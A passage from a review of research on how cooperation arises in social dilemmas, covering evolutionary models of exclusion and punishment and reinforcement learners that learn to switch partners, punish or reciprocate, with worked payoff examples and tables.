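When groups could exclude candidates, whether cooperation evolved from a population of defectors depended on the voting rule. It did if admission had to be unanimous or if candidates had to meet the average of the members' standards. It did not if one favourable vote was enough, because the most lenient member then decided for everyone. Nakamaru and Yokoyama compare the unanimous rule with admission to savings clubs, whose members pay into a common fund and take turns receiving it. A member of one such club on the Japanese island of Sado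 told them in 2013 that newcomers needed everyone's approval.

Excluding a defector does not reduce the excluder's payoff in this model, so the model does not address who would bear such a loss. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012), excluders contribute to the public good and lose some payoff for each defector they shut out. The remaining members then share the pot, so the excluder recovers some or all of the loss.

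In the five-player game used earlier, a lone punisher among four defectors ended with −1.6. A lone excluder with the same cost of 0.3 per defector ends with 0.8, because it contributes 1, spends 1.2 on excluding and keeps the whole pot of 3. The defectors get 0. Excluders can therefore spread from a single agent, and by Sasaki and Uchida's formula this holds for any cost below 0.5 per defector.

Excluders also have some protection against second-order free-riders. A cooperator earns at least as much as an excluder in the same group, but cooperators sometimes play in groups that still contain defectors, and excluders never do. With a cost of 0.3, the formulas imply that excluders earn more than cooperators on average whenever there are some defectors and excluders make up less than about 21% of the population. Defectors can spread only if excluders fall below about 4.5%. A small, steady supply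 of new defectors therefore keeps excluders common enough to prevent a collapse, whereas it gradually reduces the number of punishers.

These advantages depend on the model's assumptions. If monitoring lowers excluders' payoffs even in a group with no defectors, cooperators displace them. If each excluder can exclude only one defector, excluders cannot spread in a population of defectors. The shared good must also be something that people divide up, such as a catch of fish, because excluding someone from a good like clean air does not increase anyone else's share.

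Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, put excluders and punishers into the same well-mixed population. In the optional public goods game, when only defectors were sanctioned and selection was strong, a large population consisted of peer excluders about 60% of the time and peer punishers about 40%. In a separate contest, agents contributed in advance to an exclusion pool or a punishment pool. The population then consisted of pool excluders 25% of the time, pool punishers 6%, and plain cooperators, the most common type, 37.5%. When both pools also sanctioned agents who did not support them, pool excluders took over completely.

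### Substitutes or complements

In the models by Takesue and by Wubs and colleagues, punishment and switching act mainly as substitutes. Fast switching removes the need for large fines, and punishment works best where leaving a partner is slow, greatly reduces an agent's payoff or achieves nothing. This is partly due to how the models are designed. In the game studied by Wubs and colleagues, a pair that breaks up skips the punishment stage, so an agent can't both fine and leave a partner over the same defection. Takesue's punishers can do both, but one of the two is usually enough to keep defectors in check. At intermediate switching speeds, punishment and switching do reinforce each other, because defectors leave punishers and then lose their links to cooperators as well.

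An agent can also punish in some situations and switch partners in others. Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games*, placed agents on a square lattice with half its sites empty. After each game, a punisher counts the defectors in its group. If the count is at or below a set threshold, it fines them all. Otherwise, it moves to a nearby empty site without fining anyone.

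When punishing cost little, punishers competing directly with defectors generally did best by always staying to punish. When it cost 0.7 to impose a fine of 1, they did best by punishing where defectors were few and leaving where they were many. Punishers who fled from every defector never did best against defectors, because constant movement mixes the population and breaks up clusters. But if contributions brought high enough returns for plain cooperators to survive, punishers competed better with them by leaving readily, since this saved the cost of imposing fines. Only punishers could move away in response to defectors, so the model doesn't show what happens when defectors can flee too.

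The clearest example of complementary mechanisms is punishment combined with exclusion. In *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game*, Szolnoki and Chen (2017) simulated cooperators, defectors, punishers and excluders on a square lattice, with groups of five and a multiplier of 2. Punishing reduced an agent's own payoff very little, while excluding reduced it a lot. Defectors quickly won against cooperators supported by only punishers or only excluders. When punishers and excluders were both present, they slowly eliminated the defectors together.

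The payoffs within one group show how this can happen:

| Group of five | Defector | Punisher | Excluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 punishers, 2 defectors | 0.75 | 0.20 | – |
| 2 cooperators, 1 excluder, 2 defectors | 0 | – | −0.20 |
| 2 punishers, 1 excluder, 2 defectors | −0.30 | 0.99 | −0.20 |

Without an excluder, defectors get a share of the pot that covers their fines. With an excluder but no punishers, defectors get nothing, but they still do better than the excluder, who takes a loss. With both, the fine leaves defectors worse off than the excluder, and the punishers keep almost the full gain from cooperating.

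Szolnoki and Chen found similar alliances on random networks. The one essential condition is that agents have a limited number of neighbours who stay in place long enough relative to how fast strategies change. Frequent rewiring, which helped cooperators most in Takesue's model, would probably break up these alliances.

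## Reinforcement learners that can change partners

In the evolutionary models, a defector can become a cooperator by copying a cooperating neighbour that earns more. A reinforcement learner learns from its own rewards instead of copying its neighbours, so it learns to cooperate only if cooperating brings it more reward, immediately or later, than defecting. Partner switching can therefore help only by making an agent's future partners depend on how it behaves.

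### With the same partner every time

Learners can sometimes cooperate without changing partners. Geng and colleagues analysed pairs of Q-learners that play the donation game repeatedly and remember what both of them did in the previous round. They proved that two cooperative strategies can be stable. One, described earlier, is to stop cooperating for good after a defection, but it becomes unstable when agents value the future highly and rarely explore.

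The other strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, is more robust. An agent cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different choices. Suppose two such agents are cooperating, with b = 3 and c = 1, and one of them defects once. It earns 3 instead of 2. Because the choices now differ, both defect in the next round, and it earns 0 instead of 2. Both then return to cooperating because they made the same choice. The defector gains c at once and loses b − c a round later, so defecting lowers its total discounted payoff if δ exceeds c/(b − c), here one half. This is possible only if b is more than twice c. After a mistake, the pair goes through only one round of mutual defection before cooperating again, and in simulations the learners found this strategy reliably.

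Tit-for-Tat is not stable among these learners. Against a partner who plays it, an agent does best by always cooperating if δ exceeds c/b and by always defecting otherwise, so it learns one of those strategies instead.

### When switching makes cooperation pay

Russell and colleagues removed the memory that makes such reciprocity possible. Each agent cooperates with a certain probability, regardless of what happened before, and policy-gradient learning adjusts this probability after every episode of a few rounds. An agent starts each episode with a random partner, and a fixed rule determines after each round whether the two stay together.

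The whole population learns to defect if pairs always stay together, because cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and a partner without memory can't reciprocate. It also learns to defect if pairs always separate, because the next partner is random whatever the agent did.

Out-for-Tat can change this. Consider episodes of two rounds in a population where half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%. An agent that defects in the first round gets a random partner in the second, who cooperates 50% of the time. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, which happens half the time. Nine out of ten of these partners are of the more cooperative type, so they cooperate again 82% of the time. Otherwise the agent gets a random partner. On average, its second partner cooperates 66% of the time. Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the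 chance of meeting cooperation in the second by 16 percentage points, which is worth 0.16b.

This 0.16 is the variance of the cooperation rates, the average squared distance from the mean (every agent here is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5). Russell and colleagues proved that the gain is always b times the variance. Cooperating in the second round earns nothing back, because the episode is over. The agent therefore pays c twice and gains once, and average cooperation grows only if

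b × variance > 2c

With c = 1, b = 15 is enough because it gives 2.4, but b = 10 gives only 1.6. No population can have a variance above 0.25, so this condition requires b to be more than eight times c. The paper mentions a looser minimum of four times c. The running example has b = 3, which is far too low to meet the condition in two rounds.

A partner's cooperation is informative only if agents differ in how often they cooperate. If everyone cooperates half the time, a partner who has just cooperated is no more likely to cooperate next time than a stranger, so keeping that partner gains nothing. This also limits how far cooperation can rise. As the less cooperative agents cooperate more, the variance in cooperation rates falls, and average cooperation stops rising when b times the variance is down to 2c. By the paper's equations, the two types in the example with b = 15 end up cooperating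 about 21% and 94% of the time, so average cooperation rises only from 50% to 57%.

Reverse Out-for-Tat, under which a pair stays together only if both defect, works just as well as Out-for-Tat over two rounds. An agent that cooperates in the first round always gets a random partner in the second, who cooperates 50% of the time. An agent that defects keeps its partner if the partner also defected, and such partners cooperate only 18% of the time, which brings the average down to 34%. The difference is again 16 points, but it arises because defectors get worse partners than average, whereas under Out-for-Tat cooperators get better ones. The two rules are equivalent only when the modeller imposes them on everybody, because an agent free to choose has no reason to leave a cooperator and stay with a defector.

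The condition is easier to meet in longer episodes, because cooperating in any round except the last can lead to a better partner in the next. The paper's lower bound on the gains implies that cooperation grows in three-round episodes if b times the variance exceeds 1.5c, so b = 10 is now enough in the example. The true gains are larger, since a good partner may stay for many rounds, but they differ between agents. With b = 3, the formulas imply that well into a very long episode, an extra act of cooperation eventually yields about 1.6 for an agent that cooperates 90% of the time. It yields only about 0.5 for one that cooperates 10% of the time, because that agent soon loses any good partner by defecting. Since the act itself subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff, the first agent learns to cooperate more and the second learns to cooperate less.

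### Luck and the learning rate

These results describe average learning, but chance also affects what real learners learn. An agent that happens to meet cooperative partners when it first cooperates becomes more cooperative than one that meets defectors. These chance encounters create variance in how cooperative agents become, and a higher learning rate magnifies their effect.

Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with b = 3 and c = 0.1, for which the proof requires a starting variance of at least 0.067. When every agent started at exactly 50%, the variance was zero, but a group of committed cooperators still formed under Out-for-Tat if the learning rate was high enough. In the main simulations, the starting variance was 0.05, also slightly too small, yet the population still split into cooperating and defecting groups under both Out-for-Tat and its reverse. Even with enough starting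 variance, the proof guarantees an initial rise in cooperation only for a low learning rate. The simulated conditions also made cooperation easy, since the benefit was 30 times the cost.

Geng and colleagues found a similar effect of chance among Q-learners that could not choose their partners. In a game where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, agents that used fewer games for each update escaped from defection sooner, because small samples made their estimates fluctuate more.

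### Learning whom to choose

The agents in that proof learn how often to cooperate, but their switching rule is fixed in advance. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let Q-learners learn both how to play and whom to play with. In each round, every agent sees every other agent's last move and picks a partner, who can't refuse. The two then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the running example's payoffs, each increased by 1. Each agent has one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, and receives rewards only from the game.

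With random partners, agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they also defected at first, because they had not yet learned to choose well and cooperating brought no later reward. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. This started cooperation, because agents who cooperated were chosen more often and some of the agents who chose them also cooperated.

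From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners who had just defected. Agents could see only each candidate's last action, so an exploiter could not tell an unconditional cooperator from a Tit-for-Tat player who had just cooperated. More and more of the agents it tried to exploit defected in return. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 10,000 episodes. By then, 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their previous game. After 15,000 episodes, most agents played something like Tit-for-Tat.

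Geng and colleagues' proof that Tit-for-Tat is unstable between two fixed partners doesn't rule this out. In a population that still contains both defectors and unconditional cooperators, a learner keeps meeting both types and does better by treating them differently.

However, when a Tit-for-Tat player retaliated against an exploiter, the defection went on its record, and others were less likely to choose it as a partner. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and earned the most in the middle of the process, while relying on others to keep exploiters in check. They closely resemble second-order free-riders, except that the retaliators they depend on lose partners instead of paying a fee to punish.

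The problem arises because an agent's reputation records what it did but not to whom. Geng and colleagues show that social norms can correct this by treating defection against an agent in bad standing as justified. They studied eight combinations of norm and strategy that do so in different ways. All eight can sustain cooperation among learners if agents nearly always know one another's reputations and δ exceeds c/b.

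The result of Anastassacos and colleagues also depended on how much the agents explored. When they explored more, the population went through the same phases faster but ended up less cooperative, because random defections do more harm when everyone else cooperates. When they explored too little, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Given that failure, Dasgupta and Musolesi, whose own study adds punishment, seem to overstate the result when they call partner selection robust in populations of learners.

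### How much agents need to know

Observing everyone's last action is difficult in a large population. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) found that learners who could choose their partners still reached and sustained cooperation when as few as one other agent observed each game. This held in populations of various sizes.

Agents who can't choose partners need information more often. Geng and colleagues considered learners who meet strangers, defect if they know the stranger's last act was a defection, and cooperate otherwise. This cooperation is stable only if δq exceeds c/b, where q is the chance of knowing the other agent's reputation. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, agents have to recognise a bad reputation more than 37% of the time.

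At the other extreme, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, gave agents no information about new partners. The learners defected in the first interactions with a new partner and stayed with it whatever it did. Later in the partnership they turned to Tit-for-Tat and Out-for-Tat. This is the trust-building phase that Graser and colleagues had derived for evolving populations. Encouragingly, agents learning only from their own rewards arrived at it without anyone building the strategy into the model.

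### Learning when to leave

In these simulations, each agent has one partner at a time, whereas on a network it has many at once. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (2024), Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini took the model of Santos and colleagues and let agents learn its switching rule for themselves. They used 1,000 agents with an average of 30 links each, and set b = 2 and c = 1.

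When two neighbours review their link, each sees whether the other is a cooperator or a defector and decides whether to keep it. If either ends the link, one of the two, picked at random, gets a new link to a random member of the population, and the other gets no replacement. Each learns from the payoff it receives immediately afterwards.

A cooperator linked to a defector loses 1 if the link remains. If the cooperator leaves, it has a 50% chance of getting a new partner and otherwise gets 0, so its average payoff is 0 when half the population cooperates. Leaving is better for it even if everyone else defects, because its average loss is then 0.5. A defector linked to another defector gets 0 by staying. By leaving, it gets an average of 0.5 when half the population cooperates, but only 0.05 when one agent in twenty does. Defectors therefore have good reason to learn to leave one another when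 cooperators are common, but very little reason when cooperators are rare.

More than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first 200,000 of a million updates, at every switching speed shown. The only other rule that survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to stay with every partner. When links changed fast enough compared with strategies, cooperation recovered until the whole population cooperated, and nearly all agents ended up with Out-for-Tat. When links changed too slowly, defectors took over and some agents went back to staying with every partner, since a new one would probably defect too. Leung and colleagues call this habit loyalty and see it as the main obstacle to full cooperation. It seems to be at least as much a result of cooperation collapsing, because agents had learned to leave defectors before the collapse and went back to staying only afterwards.

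Agents took time to learn Out-for-Tat, so cooperation needed faster switching than when the modeller imposed the rule from the start, and the difference grew with the number of links. Under imposed Out-for-Tat, cooperation fell again when switching was very fast, because some defectors ended up in isolated pairs. The model forbids an agent to lose its last link, so these defectors could neither leave each other nor meet a cooperator to imitate. This drop seems to result more from the model's rules than from a general danger of leaving partners too readily.

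Whether agents learned to leave their partners depended on the social dilemma. In the Snowdrift game, cooperating is the better reply to a defector. In the most extreme version that Leung and colleagues tested, a cooperator earned 1 whether its partner cooperated or defected, so it had no reason to prefer a cooperating partner. Staying became common, and cooperation levelled off at about 80%.

The agents in this model learned only which partners to link to. They still switched between cooperation and defection by imitation, as in the model of Santos and colleagues, and a stronger response to payoff differences again reduced cooperation. Leung and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder to maintain if agents also learned whether to cooperate.

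In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025) found that agents could learn to cooperate without imitation. Their agents use Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates with the value of the action the agent takes next, rather than the best one available. All agents start out linked to one another. When a pair comes up for review, either agent can end an existing link, but both have to agree to a new one. Each agent knows only the other's last action, and can cooperate with one neighbour while defecting against another.

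These agents reached full cooperation and learned both Out-for-Tat and Tit-for-Tat. The outcome still depended on how often they revised their links relative to how often they played. This is stronger evidence for partner switching than the 2024 result, because cooperators no longer benefit from defectors who copy them. It also addresses the objection that in many network models a new partner can't refuse a link. However, these agents could treat each neighbour differently, which agents in the imitation models can't do, and this probably helped.

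### Sparse networks and long paths

Network shape affects learners even when they can't choose partners. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) placed 32 Q-learners on 300 artificial networks of three kinds, with b five times c. Agents were matched at random with their neighbours, and each saw only its opponent's last action.

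Agents cooperated more on sparse networks. When every pair of agents had the same probability of being linked, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once that probability passed 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent. In networks grown by attaching newcomers to well-connected agents, defection also increased with the number of links each newcomer brought.

Son and colleagues explain this through the discount factor, δ. Against a steady Tit-for-Tat player, an agent does best by cooperating as long as δ is above c/b, which is 0.2 with these payoffs. Their agents had δ = 0.99, so cooperation should have been easy. But when an agent has many neighbours, its next opponent is likely to be a different neighbour with a different strategy, so the agent rarely experiences the consequences of its own behaviour. A large neighbourhood therefore has much the same effect as a low δ.

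The average path length, meaning the average number of links on the shortest route between two agents, also seemed to matter. In the third kind of network, agents always had four neighbours on average, but the share of links that led to random agents instead of nearby ones varied. Mutual defection stayed below 60% of games when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, and could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and reaches everyone sooner when paths are short. That is plausible, but random links also reduce clustering, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be linked to each other, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of path length.

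Geng and colleagues also found that learners cooperated sooner on sparser networks, though in a different game and for a different reason. Their agents play a public goods game in groups, and defection can degrade the shared resource, which lowers the multiplier on contributions until everyone in the group cooperates again. Agents with fewer links play fewer games between updates, so chance has more influence on what they learn and they switch from defecting to cooperating more easily.

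Group size matters separately in that model, because each defector in a larger group is less likely to trigger the damage. Cooperation is stable only in groups smaller than the good multiplier plus δ times the difference between the good and bad multipliers. With multipliers of 3 and 1.5 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 4.35, so a group of four can sustain cooperation but a group of five can't.

### When agents recognise one another

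Son and colleagues also tested partner choice, but only on complete networks, where each of the 32 agents could choose any other. Their findings on sparse networks and long paths come only from random matching and might not hold when agents choose their partners. Anastassacos and colleagues likewise let every agent choose from the whole population.

In these tests, some agents saw only a candidate's last action, while others saw its last five or ten. Mutual cooperation reached about the same final level in each case, but took roughly twice as long to peak with the longer records. Longer records help exploiters distinguish unconditional cooperators, whose histories are almost spotless, from agents who retaliate, whose histories include some defections. Exploiters therefore learn to choose unconditional cooperators. When a victim starts to retaliate, the exploiter moves on to another, so cooperation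 becomes widespread only once few easy victims remain.

Mutual cooperation fell further, to below 30% of games, when Son and colleagues added the opponent's identity to a record of one action. They attribute this to agents being able to learn a separate response to each opponent, which favours exploiters. Hardly any other agents choose an exploiter, so it has to learn only that it can exploit one particular agent. A cooperator attracts many exploiters and has to learn to retaliate against each of them separately. Without identities, it can learn one rule for all of them, which is to defect against those who have just defected.

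With records of five or ten actions, identity no longer made a statistically significant difference, and mutual cooperation stayed above 50%. Agents apparently found the longer record more useful to learn from than the name. As in the model by Hanaki and colleagues, information that protects an agent from bad partners can also help bad partners, so its effect depends on who learns to use it first.

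### How often agents may rewire

Treating partners individually did not prevent cooperation in a much larger simulation. Weng and Lee (2025), in *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, simulated up to 100,000 agents on networks with a few highly connected hubs and an average of four links per agent. Each agent keeps separate estimates for every neighbour. It also plays every neighbour in every round, so it has as many chances to learn to resist an exploiter as the exploiter has to learn to exploit it. That may be why individual treatment did less harm here than in the tests by Son and colleagues.

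At fixed intervals, an agent that cooperated while its neighbour defected may cut the link. It learns whether to do so from the rewards it has accumulated since the last opportunity. Agents that mostly cooperate then look for other cooperators, and agents that mostly defect look for other defectors. Much of the assortment is built into the model, because agents learn whether to leave but not whom to join, and defectors can't leave when a cooperator starts to retaliate.

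The payoffs also make cooperation fairly easy to sustain. The cost c varies between 0 and 0.3, and b is always 1 + c. When agents could rewire in every round, they cooperated in more than 90% of their actions for most values of c up to about 0.18, where b is still 6.6 times c. The hubs came to cooperate fully and helped to stabilise the agents around them. Leung and colleagues tested a considerably harder case, with b only twice c and 30 links per agent.

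When agents could rewire every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply once c exceeded 0.15, and agents with few links were affected most. When they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered for low values of c, mainly among hubs.

Weng and Lee then studied the decision to leave and the choice of a new partner separately, with c = 0.18. Agents who cut links at random but reconnected to cooperators achieved nearly full cooperation when they could rewire in every round, but this advantage disappeared as opportunities to rewire became rarer. Agents who learned when to cut links but reconnected at random did well at most rewiring intervals, but less well at 100 rounds. Q-learners who did both kept cooperation above 80% at every interval, which is hard to reconcile with the sharp fall in the main results.

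Bush–Mosteller learning, a simpler rule, was less reliable than Q-learning. Agents using it don't estimate future rewards. They become more likely to repeat a decision if its reward exceeds their aspiration level and less likely if it falls short. Agents who used this rule to decide when to leave still did better than agents who left and reconnected at random, but their cooperation fell more at intermediate intervals than that of Q-learners.

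Weng and Lee attribute the recovery at very long intervals to patient agents' ability to judge a relationship by its long-run rewards. The results for fixed partners suggest another explanation. Each agent in this model remembers how many of the two players cooperated in the last round, which is enough for win-stay, lose-shift. With b = 1 + c, the condition of Geng and colleagues reduces to δ > c, and δ is 0.9, so reciprocity between neighbours who seldom part could sustain cooperation without any rewiring. If so, cooperation may dip at 100 rounds because links change too slowly for cooperators to escape defectors and too quickly for neighbours to learn to reciprocate.

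## Reinforcement learners that can punish, with and without partner choice

An agent that leaves a defector may have a better partner in the next round, so its own rewards can teach it to leave. Fining a defector, by contrast, immediately lowers the agent's payoff. The agent gains only if the defector later learns to cooperate and the two meet again, and by then it has received many unrelated rewards. This makes punishment hard for reinforcement learners to learn, even apart from the incentive to let others punish. Some models avoid this difficulty by making punishment automatic.

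### When cooperators punish automatically

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, the source of the 47% baseline mentioned earlier, simulates 10,000 Q-learners on a square lattice. Each agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. When only one player defects, the defector gets T = 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. Before each move, an agent sees the number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours.

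In every round, each cooperator has a 20% chance of fining all its defecting neighbours. Each fine takes f from the defector and g from the punisher. An agent can avoid punishing only by defecting, so the model has no second-order free-riders (agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others).

When punishing costs little, cooperation rises smoothly with the fine. When the cost of punishing, g, is 0.4, weak fines reduce cooperation from 47% to almost zero. Cooperation still collapses at a fine of 0.62, but at 0.63 it recovers and settles at a high level.

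The expected payments show why weak fines do harm. With f = 0.6 and g = 0.4, they are:

| Cooperating neighbours | Fines an agent expects if it defects | Cost of punishing it expects if it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

When two neighbours cooperate, roughly the average at 47% cooperation, punishment lowers defectors' payoffs more than cooperators', but when only one does, it lowers cooperators' payoffs more. Near the threshold, cooperation falls at first in every run, and at f = 0.6 it falls too far for punishment to reverse the decline. With a fine of 0.2, punishment favours cooperators only where at least three of the four neighbours cooperate. Everywhere else, it puts cooperators at a greater disadvantage than they would have without punishment.

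The agents' Q-learning estimates show how a population recovers. In one run with f = 1 and g = 0.525, agents at first learned to value defecting more than cooperating, however many cooperators were nearby. Later, they came to prefer cooperating when the group of five had at least two cooperators, counting themselves, but still preferred defecting when there were fewer. Small clusters of cooperators could then hold together, and defectors at their edges learned to cooperate. If the clusters disappear before this preference develops, hardly any agent has enough cooperators around it to learn to prefer cooperating.

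Another run with the same settings ended in almost complete defection. When the simulation raised g step by step and then lowered it, cooperation at a given cost depended on whether g was rising or falling. A fine that can maintain cooperation may therefore be too small to restore it, as in Lim and Capraro's model of trust. Recovery is also very slow. A circular patch of cooperators kept expanding over tens of millions of rounds, far longer than any experiment with people could last.

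### How large the fine must be, and who pays

Abrupt transitions can occur even if punishing doesn't reduce the punisher's payoff. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated 40,000 agents on a lattice, each playing in five overlapping five-player public goods games. A defector loses 0.5 for each cooperating neighbour, and no agent gives up any payoff to impose this fine.

An agent that contributes to all five games gives up 5 and gets back an amount equal to the multiplier from its own contributions, so without fines, contributing is worthwhile only if the multiplier exceeds 5. An agent with two cooperating neighbours is fined 1 for defecting, which lowers the threshold to 4. In the simulations, populations switched from full defection to full cooperation as the multiplier rose from 4.0 to 4.3.

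With a fine of 1.1 per cooperating neighbour, cooperation was complete at a multiplier of 3.0, absent at 3.1 and restored at higher values. Yang and colleagues conclude that excessive fines distort the agents' incentives. Chance could also explain this pattern, because full cooperation and full defection are both self-sustaining at these values. Full defection sustains itself because a defector surrounded by defectors pays no fine.

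These populations could also recover from universal defection, taking about 30 rounds of training when the multiplier was 4.5. However, all the agents share one policy network, so what it learns from any agent's experience changes the behaviour of the whole population, which can't happen with independent learners.

Costly punishment does less harm if defectors have to bear its cost too. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent first trains a neural network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. The agent then punishes those actions in proportion to the predicted harm, and does so less often if earlier punishment has not reduced defection. It follows this rule whether or not it cooperates, so defecting doesn't let it avoid the cost of punishing.

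In the five-player public goods game used earlier, where defecting saves 0.4, four punishers can deter defection if each imposes a fine above 0.1. In practice, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when the cost g was at most 0.4, while a fine of 0.3 was enough at every cost tested, up to 1.4. At a cost of 0.4, the lattice model with automatic punishment needed a fine of 0.63, about three times as large as the 0.2 needed here, although the two games also differ in other ways.

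A fixed fine can also stop working when payoffs change. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, analyse an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the token must be worth at least 1. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten raises this minimum to 10.

One proposed method penalizes a defector by the difference between its reward and its victim's average reward, so the penalty grows with the payoffs. This provably makes mutual cooperation attractive at any payoff scale. However, the agents have to report their rewards truthfully and accept the adjustment, and a self-interested agent would have no reason to do either.

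Even a fine large enough to make cooperation the better choice in every round may not sustain cooperation. In *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, Komatsu (2026) studied two Q-learners that remember the previous round. Mutual cooperation yields 3, defecting against a cooperator yields 2, cooperating with a defector yields 1 and mutual defection yields 0. Always cooperating is stable, and so is win-stay, lose-shift, but so is cooperating only after both players have defected. Two agents using this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and average 1.5 a round instead of 3. Neither gains by switching to always cooperating, because the other would then always defect and leave it with 1.

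Both agents learned to cooperate unconditionally in all 1,000 trials in which they began by acting at random. When they explored only 2% of the time and started with estimates that favoured the alternating strategy, they kept to it in 993 trials. Agents that already favour a bad strategy may therefore need to explore more to discover that a fine has made cooperation worthwhile.

### Learning whether to punish

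Dasgupta and Musolesi let agents decide whether to punish. In their main experiments, five agents play 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Like the learners of Anastassacos and colleagues, the agents are Q-learners with separate neural networks for choosing a partner and for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they also have a third network for punishing.

At the start of an episode, each agent either chooses a partner, who can't refuse, or gets a random one. After each round, agents can punish their own partner, a member of another pair or both, depending on the version. Every agent also has a public reputation that accumulates over its lifetime. Cooperating adds 1 to it, punishing a defector adds 2, defecting subtracts 1 and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3.

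Punishing takes 3 from the target and 10 from the punisher, but a punisher whose target has defected gets a payment. In one version this payment is 7, so an agent that punishes a defector loses 3 overall. In the other it is 12, so the punisher gains 2 overall.

When punishing a defector reduced the punisher's reward by 3, agents did not learn to punish, and every population ended in defection. This happened with peer punishment, third-party punishment, and both together. Partner choice and reputation did not prevent it. When punishing a defector increased the punisher's reward by 2, cooperation emerged in every setting.

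Agents' limited information helps explain the failure. An agent's playing network takes in the previous moves and, in some versions, reputations, but not whether anyone has just fined the agent. The agent therefore can't respond to a fine in the next round, and fines change its behaviour only through gradual learning. In the model by Wubs and colleagues, by contrast, a single fine could reform a partner for good. With gradual learning, the punisher loses 3 at once, while any benefit comes much later and goes to everyone who meets the reformed defector. Second-order free-riding can therefore arise even among agents that have never learned to rely on others to punish.

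A good reputation could in principle offset what punishers lose by punishing, by attracting partners. But it probably helps little until cooperation has begun, because while nearly everyone defects, being chosen more often mostly brings more mutual defection.

The failure is still surprising, because agents that can choose partners but don't punish closely resemble the learners of Anastassacos and colleagues, which learned to cooperate. Those learners needed about 10,000 episodes, so 2,000 may have been too few. They also saw each candidate's last move rather than a lifetime score, which one defection hardly changes. An agent with a good record can therefore exploit several partners before its reputation suffers.

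Tang and colleagues found similar failures in games where agents move around a grid. In one, the Coin Game, each of two agents gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Standard learners with an added punishing action kept taking each other's coins. So did agents that were trained to maximise the group's total reward and had a separate network for punishing. These agents have no motive to free-ride, so part of the difficulty must be in learning what punishment achieves.

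Tang and colleagues' own method depended on identifying whom to punish. When they replaced the trained predictor of harm with a random network, total reward in the Coin Game fell from 24.6 to 0.01. Making all agents punish every detected defection, even when their earlier fines had been ineffective, had almost no effect on total reward.

### What it means to pay the punisher

Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the larger payment to systems in which enforcers could take an offender's property. But the defector loses only 3 while the punisher receives 12, so at least 9 comes from outside the population. Their positive result is therefore evidence that agents learn to punish when somebody subsidises them, but it does not show that self-interested agents can finance punishment themselves. Bonuses for punishers similarly raised cooperation in the evolutionary model by Nguyen and colleagues.

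Subsidies can also lead agents to punish indiscriminately. Tang and colleagues, who call direct rewards for punishers unrealistic, tested a method that gives agents an extra internal reward for punishing in line with the group. In the Coin Game, both agents learned to punish every action and never learned to collect coins. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents were at less risk of this because the simulation identified defectors and rewarded agents only for punishing them.

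### Peer and third-party punishment compared

With the larger payment, the three kinds of punishment led to different outcomes:

| | Peer | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation at the end | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Rise of cooperation | Sudden, around episode 350 | Earlier | Earliest |
| Antisocial punishment at the end | Almost none | Continues | Continues |
| Total reward at the end | Highest | Lower | Lowest |

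For roughly the first 140 episodes, agents who could punish only their own partners did so indiscriminately. They often fined cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. Defection became widespread, which gave agents many opportunities to discover that punishing defectors benefited them. They learned to punish only defectors, and cooperation then rose quickly. As defectors became rare, agents punished less often, so the remaining defectors had less reason to change. With partner choice, about 10% of agents still defected at the end.

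Third-party punishers targeted defectors more accurately from the start, so cooperation spread sooner. Some agents still went on fining cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the early spread of cooperation left too few defectors for every agent to learn which punishments were profitable.

These mistakes explain why the most cooperative populations had the lowest total reward. When an agent punishes a defector, it gains 2 and the defector loses 3, so their combined reward falls by 1, whereas punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many opportunities to make this mistake. The ranking by total reward depends heavily on the penalty of 10 for punishing a cooperator, and a smaller penalty could change it.

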